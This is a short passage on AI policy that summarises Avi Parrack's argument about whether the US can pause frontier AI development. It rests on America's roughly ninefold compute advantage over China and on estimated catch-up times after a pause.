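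In the US, the most common objection to a pause is that China would catch up. A country that is four months ahead can pause for four months before its rival draws level, and the US lead in AI research is only a few months. Avi Parrack of Forethought argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that America's more important advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. A leading US company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. After a four-month pause, it could rebuild its lead in about four and a half months.

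If the company kept alternating between pausing and catching up, it would on average progress at the same speed as its Chinese rival. It couldn't go any slower without eventually falling behind, so the length of the gap would depend on how fast China chose to go. Parrack also considers what could weaken the US position. China might pool its computing power when American companies can't, export controls on chips might fail, or theft could suddenly wipe out the lead. If alignment needs the many years that Lifland expects, using up the US lead won't provide enough time without an agreement that slows China down too.
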